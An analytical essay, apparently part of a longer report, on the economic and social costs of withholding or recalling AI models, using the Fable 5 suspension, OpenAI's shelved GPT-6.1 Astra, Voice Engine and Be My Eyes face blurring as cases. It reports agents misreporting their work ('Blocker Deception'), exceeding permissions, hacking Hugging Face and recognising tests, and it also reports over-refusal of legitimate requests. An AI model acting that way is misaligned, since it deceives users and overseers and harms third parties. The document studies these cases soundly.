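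Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier for the problem that had prompted the order. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious ways round those safeguards quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on protocols and standards but did not elaborate, so it is hard to tell which of these promises the government insisted on.

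### The danger in dispute

The order concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. According to Axios, the administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had carried out a review, and said the law did not require one.

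In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow problem. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the leading developers from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. It later reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could produce the results in Amazon's report.

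If Anthropic is right about that, the order prevented very little harm from the reported method, because anyone could have got the same results from Opus 4.8 during the shutdown. The order may still have been useful as a precaution while officials checked for a more serious weakness, which Anthropic thinks someone will probably find eventually. Commerce's evaluation might settle the matter, but Kessler did not describe its contents.

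The shutdown was also indiscriminate. It stopped every legitimate use along with every misuse, which gives it a Targetedness Ratio of 1 in Anderljung and Hazell's terms if each lost use counts equally. The new classifier is much more selective. By Anthropic's account, it blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8. These diverted requests are a part of the order's social cost that began the day the shutdown ended.

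### A ceiling on Anthropic's loss

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 June, according to the Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The article takes the figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the prospectus that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. That revenue averages about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion for the 18 full days from 13 to 30 June.

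Sales were growing so fast that the daily figure in late June was probably above the quarter's average. The newsletter thezvi puts revenue for the next quarter at $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day. At that rate, 18 days of sales would be worth $3.3 billion, which is a safer upper limit.

Anthropic lost far less than either figure. It took in the $11.6 billion despite the shutdown, so it collected most of the $2.3 billion. Customers who could not buy Fable 5 could still buy Opus 4.8. Subscriptions also included Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so subscribers' use of it would have added no revenue for the first ten of the 18 days.

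Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to the prospectus, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue. Taking 80 per cent of the ceiling, or $1.8 billion, would not be a sound estimate of the revenue at stake, because Opus 4.8 was also less than six months old in June and stayed on sale throughout.

This rough estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue uses some invented numbers. The Indian Express (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use. Suppose Fable 5 would have accounted for 15 per cent of those sales, or $275 million over the 18 days. Suppose also that customers moved four fifths of this work to Opus 4.8 at half the price (Opus 4.6 cost half as much as Fable 5) and took the rest to rivals. Anthropic would then have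 kept $110 million and lost $165 million.

The private cost is lost profit, which is smaller still. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing in the first half of the year. If it saved that fraction of each lost sale, its lost profit was about $75 million, or 3 per cent of the $2.3 billion. The loss could have been somewhat higher, because the 55 per cent includes the cost of training new models, which does not fall when a sale is lost. It could also have been lower, because Anthropic was short of chips in June and could have sold some of the freed capacity to other customers. The 15 per cent is the least reliable number in the estimate, and the result is proportional to it.

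### Costs beyond lost sales

The order may have cost Anthropic more through its effect on investors than through lost profit. The company had recently filed confidentially to sell shares, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. If the shutdown had lowered that value by 0.1 per cent, the loss would have been $900 million, twelve times the estimated lost profit. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) said that investors now had to consider whether the valuation allowed for a government willing to switch off the company's main product overnight.

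Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the June controls among the company's risks. The company warns that similar action could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome.

Its growth did slow afterwards, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. But thezvi gives several reasons for this other than the shutdown, including customers' dislike of some Opus models, Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so it would be a mistake to attribute the slowdown to the shutdown.

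The prospectus also warns, according to Yeni Şafak, that the safety measures Anthropic chooses for itself could make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors that accept no such limits. The 80 per cent figure helps explain why this would worry an investor. If models earn most of their money while they are new, a month's delay before launch takes away a month of the best sales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

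Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This is one of the few published figures that help estimate what stricter enforcement would cost a developer. Only part of that revenue is relevant to dangerous capabilities, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone.

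### What users lost

Nobody has published the number of people who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The "hundreds of millions" in Anthropic's objection presumably refers to everyone who had access to the model.

The best documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company said the shutdown disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers.

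Legion had a reason to emphasize its losses, because it wanted a court to block the order quickly. It had built its product before Fable 5 existed, and it could still use Opus 4.8. Its engineers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so it is hard to believe they could not work without it. Legion's better argument was that a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field cannot catch up later. But every competitor lost Fable 5 on the same evening, so Legion fell behind only those that had been relying on something else.

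The order also hurt people who were not customers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, which may have delayed findings that others could have used. Security teams lost Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied specialists had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the model offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. Partners who had used Mythos Preview since April probably lost less, because the order did not name that model and they may have been able to go back to it.

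The only published numbers on switching come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article that appeared on a personal website and gets some dates wrong. It uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of the text that users sent fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. The share of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers.

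Its own data support a milder reading. Fable 5's launch week was unusually good for Anthropic, so the week before, when Anthropic's share was 19.1 per cent, is a fairer starting point. Total traffic grew by about a third over the month, so Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more text in the last week of June than before the launch. The timing also points to another cause. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM traffic was below its usual level. It jumped the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable model that would have won customers anyway.

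Developers disagreed about how good a substitute GLM-5.2 was. Some reported building two working programs with it over a weekend for $20 and noticing nothing wrong. Others complained that its reasoning went in circles.

The invented sales figures also imply a minimum social cost. About $50 million of the $75 million in lost profit comes from customers who went back to Opus 4.8. No rival gained that money, so it is a loss to society as well as to Anthropic. These customers had been willing to pay twice as much for Fable 5, so its better answers were worth at least the price difference to them. Any value beyond that is lost consumer surplus, which adds to the social cost. The other $25 million comes from customers who left, and rivals may have earned much of it. On these assumptions, the social cost was at least $50 million, and it would exceed the private cost if lost surplus and spillovers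 together came to more than about $25 million.

### Withdrawing a tool and never offering it

A business that never had Fable 5 would have lost only the difference between its answers and those of the next best model. A business that had it and lost it also had to undo what it had built around the model, such as instructions written to suit it, tests, and promises to its own customers. For N users and a gap of T days,

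cost of never offering = N × d × T

cost of withdrawing = N × (s + d × T)

where d is what each user loses per day with the next best tool and s is the one-off cost of switching. The days of use before a withdrawal are a benefit, so a release followed by a recall can still leave users better off than no release, provided those days were worth more than s.

Three days after a launch, both N and s are small. The figures below are invented and compare an 18-day gap at that point with the same gap a year later.

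| | After 3 days | After a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switching cost per user | $50 | $500 |
| Daily loss per user | $2 | $2 |
| Cost of never offering, 18 days | $3.6 million | $36 million |
| Cost of withdrawing, 18 days | $8.6 million | $536 million |

The withdrawal would cost about 60 times as much with ten times as many users and ten times the switching cost. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a similar judgement by the technology research firm Forrester that Anthropic's direct loss was limited because large customers had not yet built Fable 5 into their systems.

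Customers also did not know how long the gap would last, because Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". A customer who knew that Fable 5 would return on 1 July could have put off some work for 18 days. Some customers must therefore have paid to switch when waiting would have been cheaper, and others waited longer than they would have chosen to.

Some costs continue after the model returns. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns American companies that "generally available" is now conditional. A company that responds by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready pays for that every month, whether or not another shutdown comes.

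A longer shutdown would also have kept out people who had not yet started using the model. If another 5,000 people a day would have started using it, the 18-day withdrawal in the first column would cost $10 million. A 180-day withdrawal would be ten times as long but would cost 20 times as much, $203 million. If rivals caught up steadily over the 180 days, the cost of the longer withdrawal would fall to about $77 million.

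That catching up would help users but hurt Anthropic. Its models seem to earn most of their revenue in six months, and eighteen days is about a tenth of that. A six-month shutdown would have used up nearly all of that time, and customers who had spent those months building on another company's model would have had to pay the switching cost again to come back.

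## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September. In internal tests, the model reported its own work less accurately than GPT-6 Astra did, and it sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. No customer had built anything on it, so nobody had to pay to switch to another model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so users waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better model, depending on the planned October date.

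### Limits on GPT-6 Astra's security functions

GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that the model could reach this level. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Businesses got the model first so they could repair flaws in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this approach to Anthropic's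 restricted release of Mythos.

OpenAI tightened these limits in November. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, it ran arbitrary code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the new limits block some legitimate research, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security work it permits. Only a small, separately approved group gets a version that refuses less. Other security testers gained nothing from the new model's extra skill and would have been better off staying with GPT-6 Astra while it was still on sale.

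### Why OpenAI shelved the new model

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at doing long jobs without human help. It also wrote better and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less reliable in explaining what it had done, and that it sometimes continued without asking the user, or turned to outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

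Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off in which an agent that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to push through limits. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the Journal did not name.

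According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than models OpenAI had sold earlier in the year.

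OpenAI accepted some regression in its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section titled "Blocker Deception". The fault closely resembles one of the two that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have had a milder form of it, or OpenAI may have been willing to accept more of it. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores to tell which.

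The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean the behaviour of OpenAI's models is getting worse, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's loss

GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so most customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra kept paying for the older model. A firm gains less from a better product if that product mainly takes sales from its own older one, which economists call the replacement effect. The private cost excludes the money OpenAI had already spent on training, because that money was gone whether or not it released the model.

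OpenAI's loss therefore depends on two things: how many customers the new model would have won or kept, and how much more OpenAI would have charged for it. Suppose a million people would have used GPT-6.1 Astra, and that each would have found it worth $1 a day more than the next best model. Suppose also that 20,000 of them would have come from rivals, each bringing $2 a day in profit at GPT-6 Astra's price. These figures are invented. Over 47 days, and leaving out spillovers, the costs in millions of dollars would be:

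| | Same price as GPT-6 Astra | 60 cents a day more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Private cost | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Lost consumer surplus | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| Rivals' extra profit | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Social cost | 47.0 | 47.0 |

OpenAI would bear 4 per cent of the social cost in the first column and 64 per cent in the second. Its later pricing suggests that the first figure is more accurate. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less per token than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If a customer's bill for the same jobs fell that much, the customer would have to run more than three times as many jobs to keep OpenAI's revenue from falling. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been similarly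 efficient, releasing it might have reduced OpenAI's short-run revenue, though OpenAI would also have spent less on computing.

Customers also seem to have cared more about speed and price than about greater capability. Sam Altman said users had been asking for GPT-6 Astra to be faster and cheaper, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026). On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. It also began selling a faster version of GPT-6 Astra to businesses and to individuals on a new $500-a-month plan. OpenAI could therefore earn more from its heaviest users without giving them a more capable model.

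There is no public evidence that customers left over the cancellation, although they could have switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was already on sale. thezvi reports that Anthropic had trailed OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but that by November its Claude Fable 5.2 was level with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may well have lost some business that autumn. But customers who left because Anthropic's models had improved might have left even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been on sale, so a fall in OpenAI's market share would not measure the cost of shelving it.

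OpenAI also kept the base model, which it hopes to train further into future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of these, reusing the base model shortened the wait for a new model and reduced the loss to OpenAI and its customers. A developer that had to train a new base model would have had a much stronger reason to release the flawed version.

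### What users went without

GPT-6 Astra was probably the best substitute for GPT-6.1 Astra for most of the hardest work, so the social cost of withholding the new model depends on how much better it was and how long that difference lasted.

GPT-6.1 Sol is slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so it did not narrow the gap in quality. It matched the larger model on a test of software development at about a fifth of the cost, and came within 2.1 points of it on long computer tasks at about a seventh of the cost. On 26 October OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra, which performed on a par with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at a tenth of the price per token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. These cheap models reduced the number of people who would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra, and people who were satisfied with Sol lost nothing when OpenAI shelved the more expensive model.

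The remaining people who lost out were those with tasks that GPT-6 Astra could not quite do. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores give a rough idea of what they missed. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have done as well, a laboratory with 100 such tasks got about nine results up to 47 days late. The gap may have been wider in law. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, said GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks on its legal benchmark as GPT-6 Astra.

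These comparisons come from OpenAI and one of its customers, and they describe a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably overstate what users lost in October, because OpenAI had longer to improve that model. They would understate the loss if OpenAI made the model less capable so that it would behave better.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a hospital harms an organization that may never have paid the developer. An agent that exceeds its instructions is more likely to harm its own user, which it can do by deleting files, buying something the user didn't want, or reporting that a program works when it doesn't. The user can cancel the subscription, demand a refund and warn colleagues, so the developer bears more of this harm than of harm to strangers.

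A customer may also refuse to buy the model. Suppose GPT-6 Astra saves her $16 on each task and a new model saves $20, but the new model's unauthorised actions cost her an average of $5 a task, compared with 50 cents for the old one. The social cost of withholding the new model is $4 a task and the harm averted is $4.50, so withholding is better by 50 cents a task. A customer who knew these numbers would keep the old model anyway, so the developer would lose almost no sales by withholding the new one.

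When the harm falls on both groups, the calculation is

developer's share of harm = c × H<sub>c</sub> + s × H<sub>s</sub>

where H<sub>c</sub> and H<sub>s</sub> are the expected harm to customers and to strangers, and c and s are the fractions of each that the developer pays for. Suppose that c is 60 per cent and s is 10 per cent, that releasing a model would do $100 million of harm, and that withholding it would cost the developer $30 million in profit. If $90 million of the harm falls on customers, the developer would pay for $55 million, so it withholds the model. If $90 million falls on strangers, it would pay for only $15 million, so it releases a model that does exactly as much damage.

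Deception weakens this incentive, because customers can't complain about damage they haven't discovered. If the model's false reports kept customers from noticing two-thirds of the harm done to them, c would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. The developer would then pay for $19 million of the harm even when most of it fell on customers, and it would release the model. OpenAI may therefore have had less commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports than its other fault, even though the reports made that fault harder to detect.

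An agent that exceeds its authority can also affect systems that don't belong to its user. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents running a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Digital Trends reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites.

OpenAI was running the Hugging Face agents itself, so it could not easily blame anyone else. If a customer's agent did the same thing, the customer might take much of the blame. In late September, though, OpenAI had reason to expect a large share of the blame for any new incident, because a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models over what it called a separate problem. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence of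 what OpenAI would do with a similar model when it was under less scrutiny.

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can reduce both kinds of harm by making it ask permission more often. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide says the model may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. Developers can tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive.

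Each question takes up the user's time, so users will want fewer of them than would be best for strangers. Suppose answering a question costs a user $5, and an unwanted action would cost her $2,000. She would want the agent to ask whenever the chance that the action is unwanted exceeds 1 in 400. If the same action would also do $18,000 of damage to someone else, it would be best for society if the agent asked whenever that chance exceeded 1 in 4,000. A developer that let customers choose the threshold could satisfy them while leaving strangers exposed to this damage.

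## Voice cloning and face description withheld from disabled users

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Two earlier OpenAI decisions affected disabled people, whose alternatives differed much more between the two cases. In 2024 the company held back Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, although others were already selling similar tools. In 2023 it stopped an app from describing faces to blind people, who had no comparable software.

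### Voice Engine

Voice Engine uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read written text in that person's voice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned how different people speak from recordings paired with transcripts. To imitate a new voice, it starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the sound closely matches how the person in the recording would say the words. It needs no extra training for each speaker, which makes it equally convenient for patients and fraudsters.

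OpenAI built the model in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, which came from professional actors. A year later it began letting a few partners create their own voices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced these trials on 29 March 2024 and described several uses. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. Livox, which makes communication software for people who cannot speak, could now offer them voices that did not sound robotic and stayed the same across languages.

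Doctors at Lifespan, a non-profit American health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of Alexis Bogan, aged 21, who had lost her fluent speech after surgeons removed a tumour near the back of her brain. The doctors took the 15 seconds of audio they needed from a video she had made for a school project. O'Brien (2024), in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*, reports that she now carries the cloned voice on her phone.

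OpenAI decided against a wide release because criminals could use the model to impersonate people. It was especially worried about the 2024 American election. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of voters in New Hampshire had already received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Its partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. Before any broad release, OpenAI wanted a way to verify that speakers had agreed, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not copy.

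The New Hampshire caller presumably used a tool already on sale, since Fortune notes that several start-ups sold voice cloning, some of it to the general public. Withholding Voice Engine therefore did little to stop a determined fraudster. It may have done more to stop casual misuse, because ChatGPT would have made voice cloning available to far more people. BGR was glad that the tool was still restricted more than a year later, and worried that ordinary users might clone a friend's voice for fun.

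By October 2026 OpenAI had still not made voice cloning generally available. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to "Custom Voices", but only for "eligible customers", and aimed it at companies that wanted a distinctive brand voice. OpenAI's current developer instructions keep that limit. Since 16 October, any developer who buys access to OpenAI's models can create a voice from a written description, according to menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description*, but this does not copy a real person's voice. ChatGPT itself offers only preset voices, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live*.

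The rules for eligible customers suit companies better than patients. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence of consent aloud, and the voice in that recording has to match the voice in the sample. Someone who has already lost her speech can't do this, so unless OpenAI makes exceptions, the check that protects people from fraudsters also prevents her from copying her own earlier voice. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings, which is plenty for a company's advertising, but a hospital might soon reach the limit.

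### Where patients could get a voice instead

Whether another tool could replace Voice Engine depended on how much recorded speech the patient had. The Scottish company CereProc made a voice for the film critic Roger Ebert in 2010 from hours of his broadcasts. *Making my voice and owning its future* describes his case and Apple's Personal Voice, for which the user reads aloud for 15 minutes. Personal Voice works for someone who knows that an illness will take their speech. Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, investigating whether AI could capture patients' voices before major tongue surgery at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru. Bogan had no such preparation, only a school video, so she needed a tool that could work from seconds of sound.

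By 2025 at least one rival of OpenAI offered voice cloning to patients. *Banking on My Voice*, a first-person account of motor neurone disease, describes a voice that ElevenLabs produced from a short recording made before the illness. The writer got it free because of the diagnosis, and thought it closely resembled the lost voice. The system might misread an abbreviation such as "MT" for "mount", but the writer preferred it to earlier systems. One patient's satisfaction is weak evidence of quality in general, but the account does show that a patient without access to OpenAI's model could get a good copy elsewhere for free.

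For most patients, then, the loss from OpenAI's decision was probably the wait until they found another supplier, plus any difference in quality. No published comparison shows how much better or worse Voice Engine would have sounded. Patients who did not know such tools existed would have lost more, and a general release in ChatGPT might have reached some of them.

### Face descriptions in Be My Eyes

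Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people to sighted volunteers by phone. In March 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer questions about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that nearly 200 testers took part at first, and that the group had grown to 16,000 by September and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

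Testers wanted to know what they themselves looked like, as well as the people they met and people on social media. One valued the descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, told a reporter that he could "interrogate images" for the first time. But by mid-2023, according to the Deccan Herald, the app had stopped giving him information about faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons.

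OpenAI had several reasons for withholding descriptions of faces. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, and a passer-by in a blind person's photograph has not given it. The model could recognise some public figures, and an OpenAI researcher warned that it might mistake one technology executive for another. The company also feared that the model would make judgements about people's gender or emotions. Wrong answers are a particular problem for blind users, who may have no way to check them. Mosen's version once described nonexistent buttons on a remote control.

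In September the restriction became much stricter. David Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, says that for about a week the app rejected any picture with a face in it, so users also got no description of the clothes, or of the lake and mountains in the background. He adds that the privacy concern had some basis, because the app had once told him a person's name without his asking.

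Be My Eyes responded on 18 September in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It distinguished describing a face, which users were asking for, from identifying the person. It said that without descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a description tells a blind user what any sighted stranger can see, while a name may be something a stranger would not know.

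Descriptions of faces returned the next morning, but OpenAI kept its block on names. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify someone. The narrower rule restored most of what users had lost while still blocking the riskiest requests. It still denied help to a blind person at a party who might reasonably want to know which of her friends had just walked in. OpenAI said it hoped to find a way to offer that someday.

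AI tools that describe images are now widespread. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026) treats image description as one of three common uses of AI in assistive technology. Blind people use Be My Eyes as a kind of mirror, though its comments can reflect conventional ideas of beauty. Users of AI visual assistants also still complain of mistakes.

In the summer of 2023 there was much less choice. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could also describe pictures, but it used OpenAI's technology and hid faces too. Older software was weaker, and *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) judges Be My AI superior to similar applications. The best alternative was probably a person. Be My Eyes had 6.3 million volunteers, according to its *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023), and any of them could describe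 a face. But many people would hesitate to show a stranger their family albums, or to ask one every morning how they look.

### Substitutes and prices

The two cases differ in price as well as in whether rivals sold the same thing. OpenAI could have charged for cloned voices, while Be My AI was free. The cases therefore fit the pattern that a developer loses more than its users when rivals sell the same thing, and less when nobody does, but they don't establish it. The invented figures below separate the effect of price from the effect of rivals. They assume 10,000 users, a tool worth $50 a month to each of them, and no running costs. The rival's tool, where there is one, costs the same and is worth $48.

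| Dollars a month | $10 price, close rival | $10 price, no rival | Free, no rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private cost | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Lost consumer surplus | 20,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Rival's extra profit | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Social cost | 20,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Removing the rival multiplies the social cost by 25 but leaves the developer's loss unchanged. The developer loses nothing in the last column because it never charged for the tool. OpenAI lost little by blocking face descriptions, mainly because the tool was free, while users lost a lot because they had no alternative. This is an extreme case of Spence's point about specialist buyers, because a developer earns nothing extra from a free tool however much a user values it.

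Complaints did not put much pressure on OpenAI either. Redmond says some angry users blamed Be My Eyes, although the rule came from OpenAI, whose model it used. OpenAI had a strong reason to be cautious, because describing faces carried legal risk and earned it nothing from these users.

The total loss was limited because the strictest version lasted about a week and affected only testers. If a fifth of the 25,000 daily requests included a face, and each lost description was worth $2 to the user, the testers lost about $70,000 that week. A permanent block on faces would have cost Be My Eyes' roughly 500,000 blind and low-vision users $114 million a year if they had all used the tool as often as the testers did, though keen testers probably used it more than most people would. Voice Engine has been unavailable to most people for years, so even a small loss per patient may have added up to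 more than the testers lost in September 2023.

### Why willingness to pay understates some losses

The $2 in that estimate represents the most a user would pay for a description. Economists usually use willingness to pay to measure consumer surplus, but it depends on what people can afford as well as on how much they benefit. One user who commented on Lane's (2023) forum post, *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, was grateful that the app was free and hoped their parents would allow a newer phone for taking better pictures, because cost was becoming "a major issue". That user might have paid very little for Be My AI and still benefited greatly from it.

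For a small benefit, the relationship is roughly

willingness to pay = benefit ÷ value of an extra dollar

Both terms on the right measure well-being, and an extra dollar adds more to the well-being of someone with less money. A common assumption is that a dollar's value halves when income doubles. Two people who benefit equally from a restored voice would then pay the same percentage of their incomes for it. If that is 1 per cent, someone who earns $15,000 a year would pay $150 a year, and someone who earns $90,000 would pay $900.

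Adding up these amounts can rank features in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 people on the higher income want one feature, 5,000 people on the lower income want another, and every user would benefit equally. The first feature has a total value of $900,000 and the second $750,000, although the second would do five times as much good. This matters particularly for assistive tools, because a disability often reduces what a person can earn.

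Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users how much money they would accept to give up a tool. Income affects these answers less than it affects what people say they would pay, because someone with no savings can refuse $500 even though they could never pay it. But income still matters, since $100 is more tempting to a person who is behind on the rent.

There is still a case for using willingness to pay, because it lets users decide what matters to them and puts benefits in the same unit as costs. A government can also choose the policy with the largest total value in dollars and help poorer people through taxes and welfare payments. That argument is weaker when the help never arrives, and a developer that withholds a feature does not normally compensate the people who needed it.

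### Counting years of health instead

Health economists often avoid the problem by measuring benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and death counts as zero.

One way to find the fraction is to ask people how much life they would trade for better health. If someone is indifferent between ten years without speech and eight years in full health, a year without speech has a weight of 0.8. The gain from a treatment or a tool is then

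QALYs gained = number of people × increase in weight × years

Suppose a cloned voice raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.80 to 0.82. Over one year, the patient gains 0.02 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a health service will pay $50,000 per QALY, the voice is worth $1,000 a year, whether the patient earns $15,000 or $90,000.

The result depends heavily on how the questionnaire describes health. The widely used EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but has no separate question about speech or sight. A patient who recovers her own voice may feel less anxious and find daily life easier, and her score would reflect some of that. A blind father's score would probably reflect little of what he gains from hearing what his daughter looks like in her school photograph.

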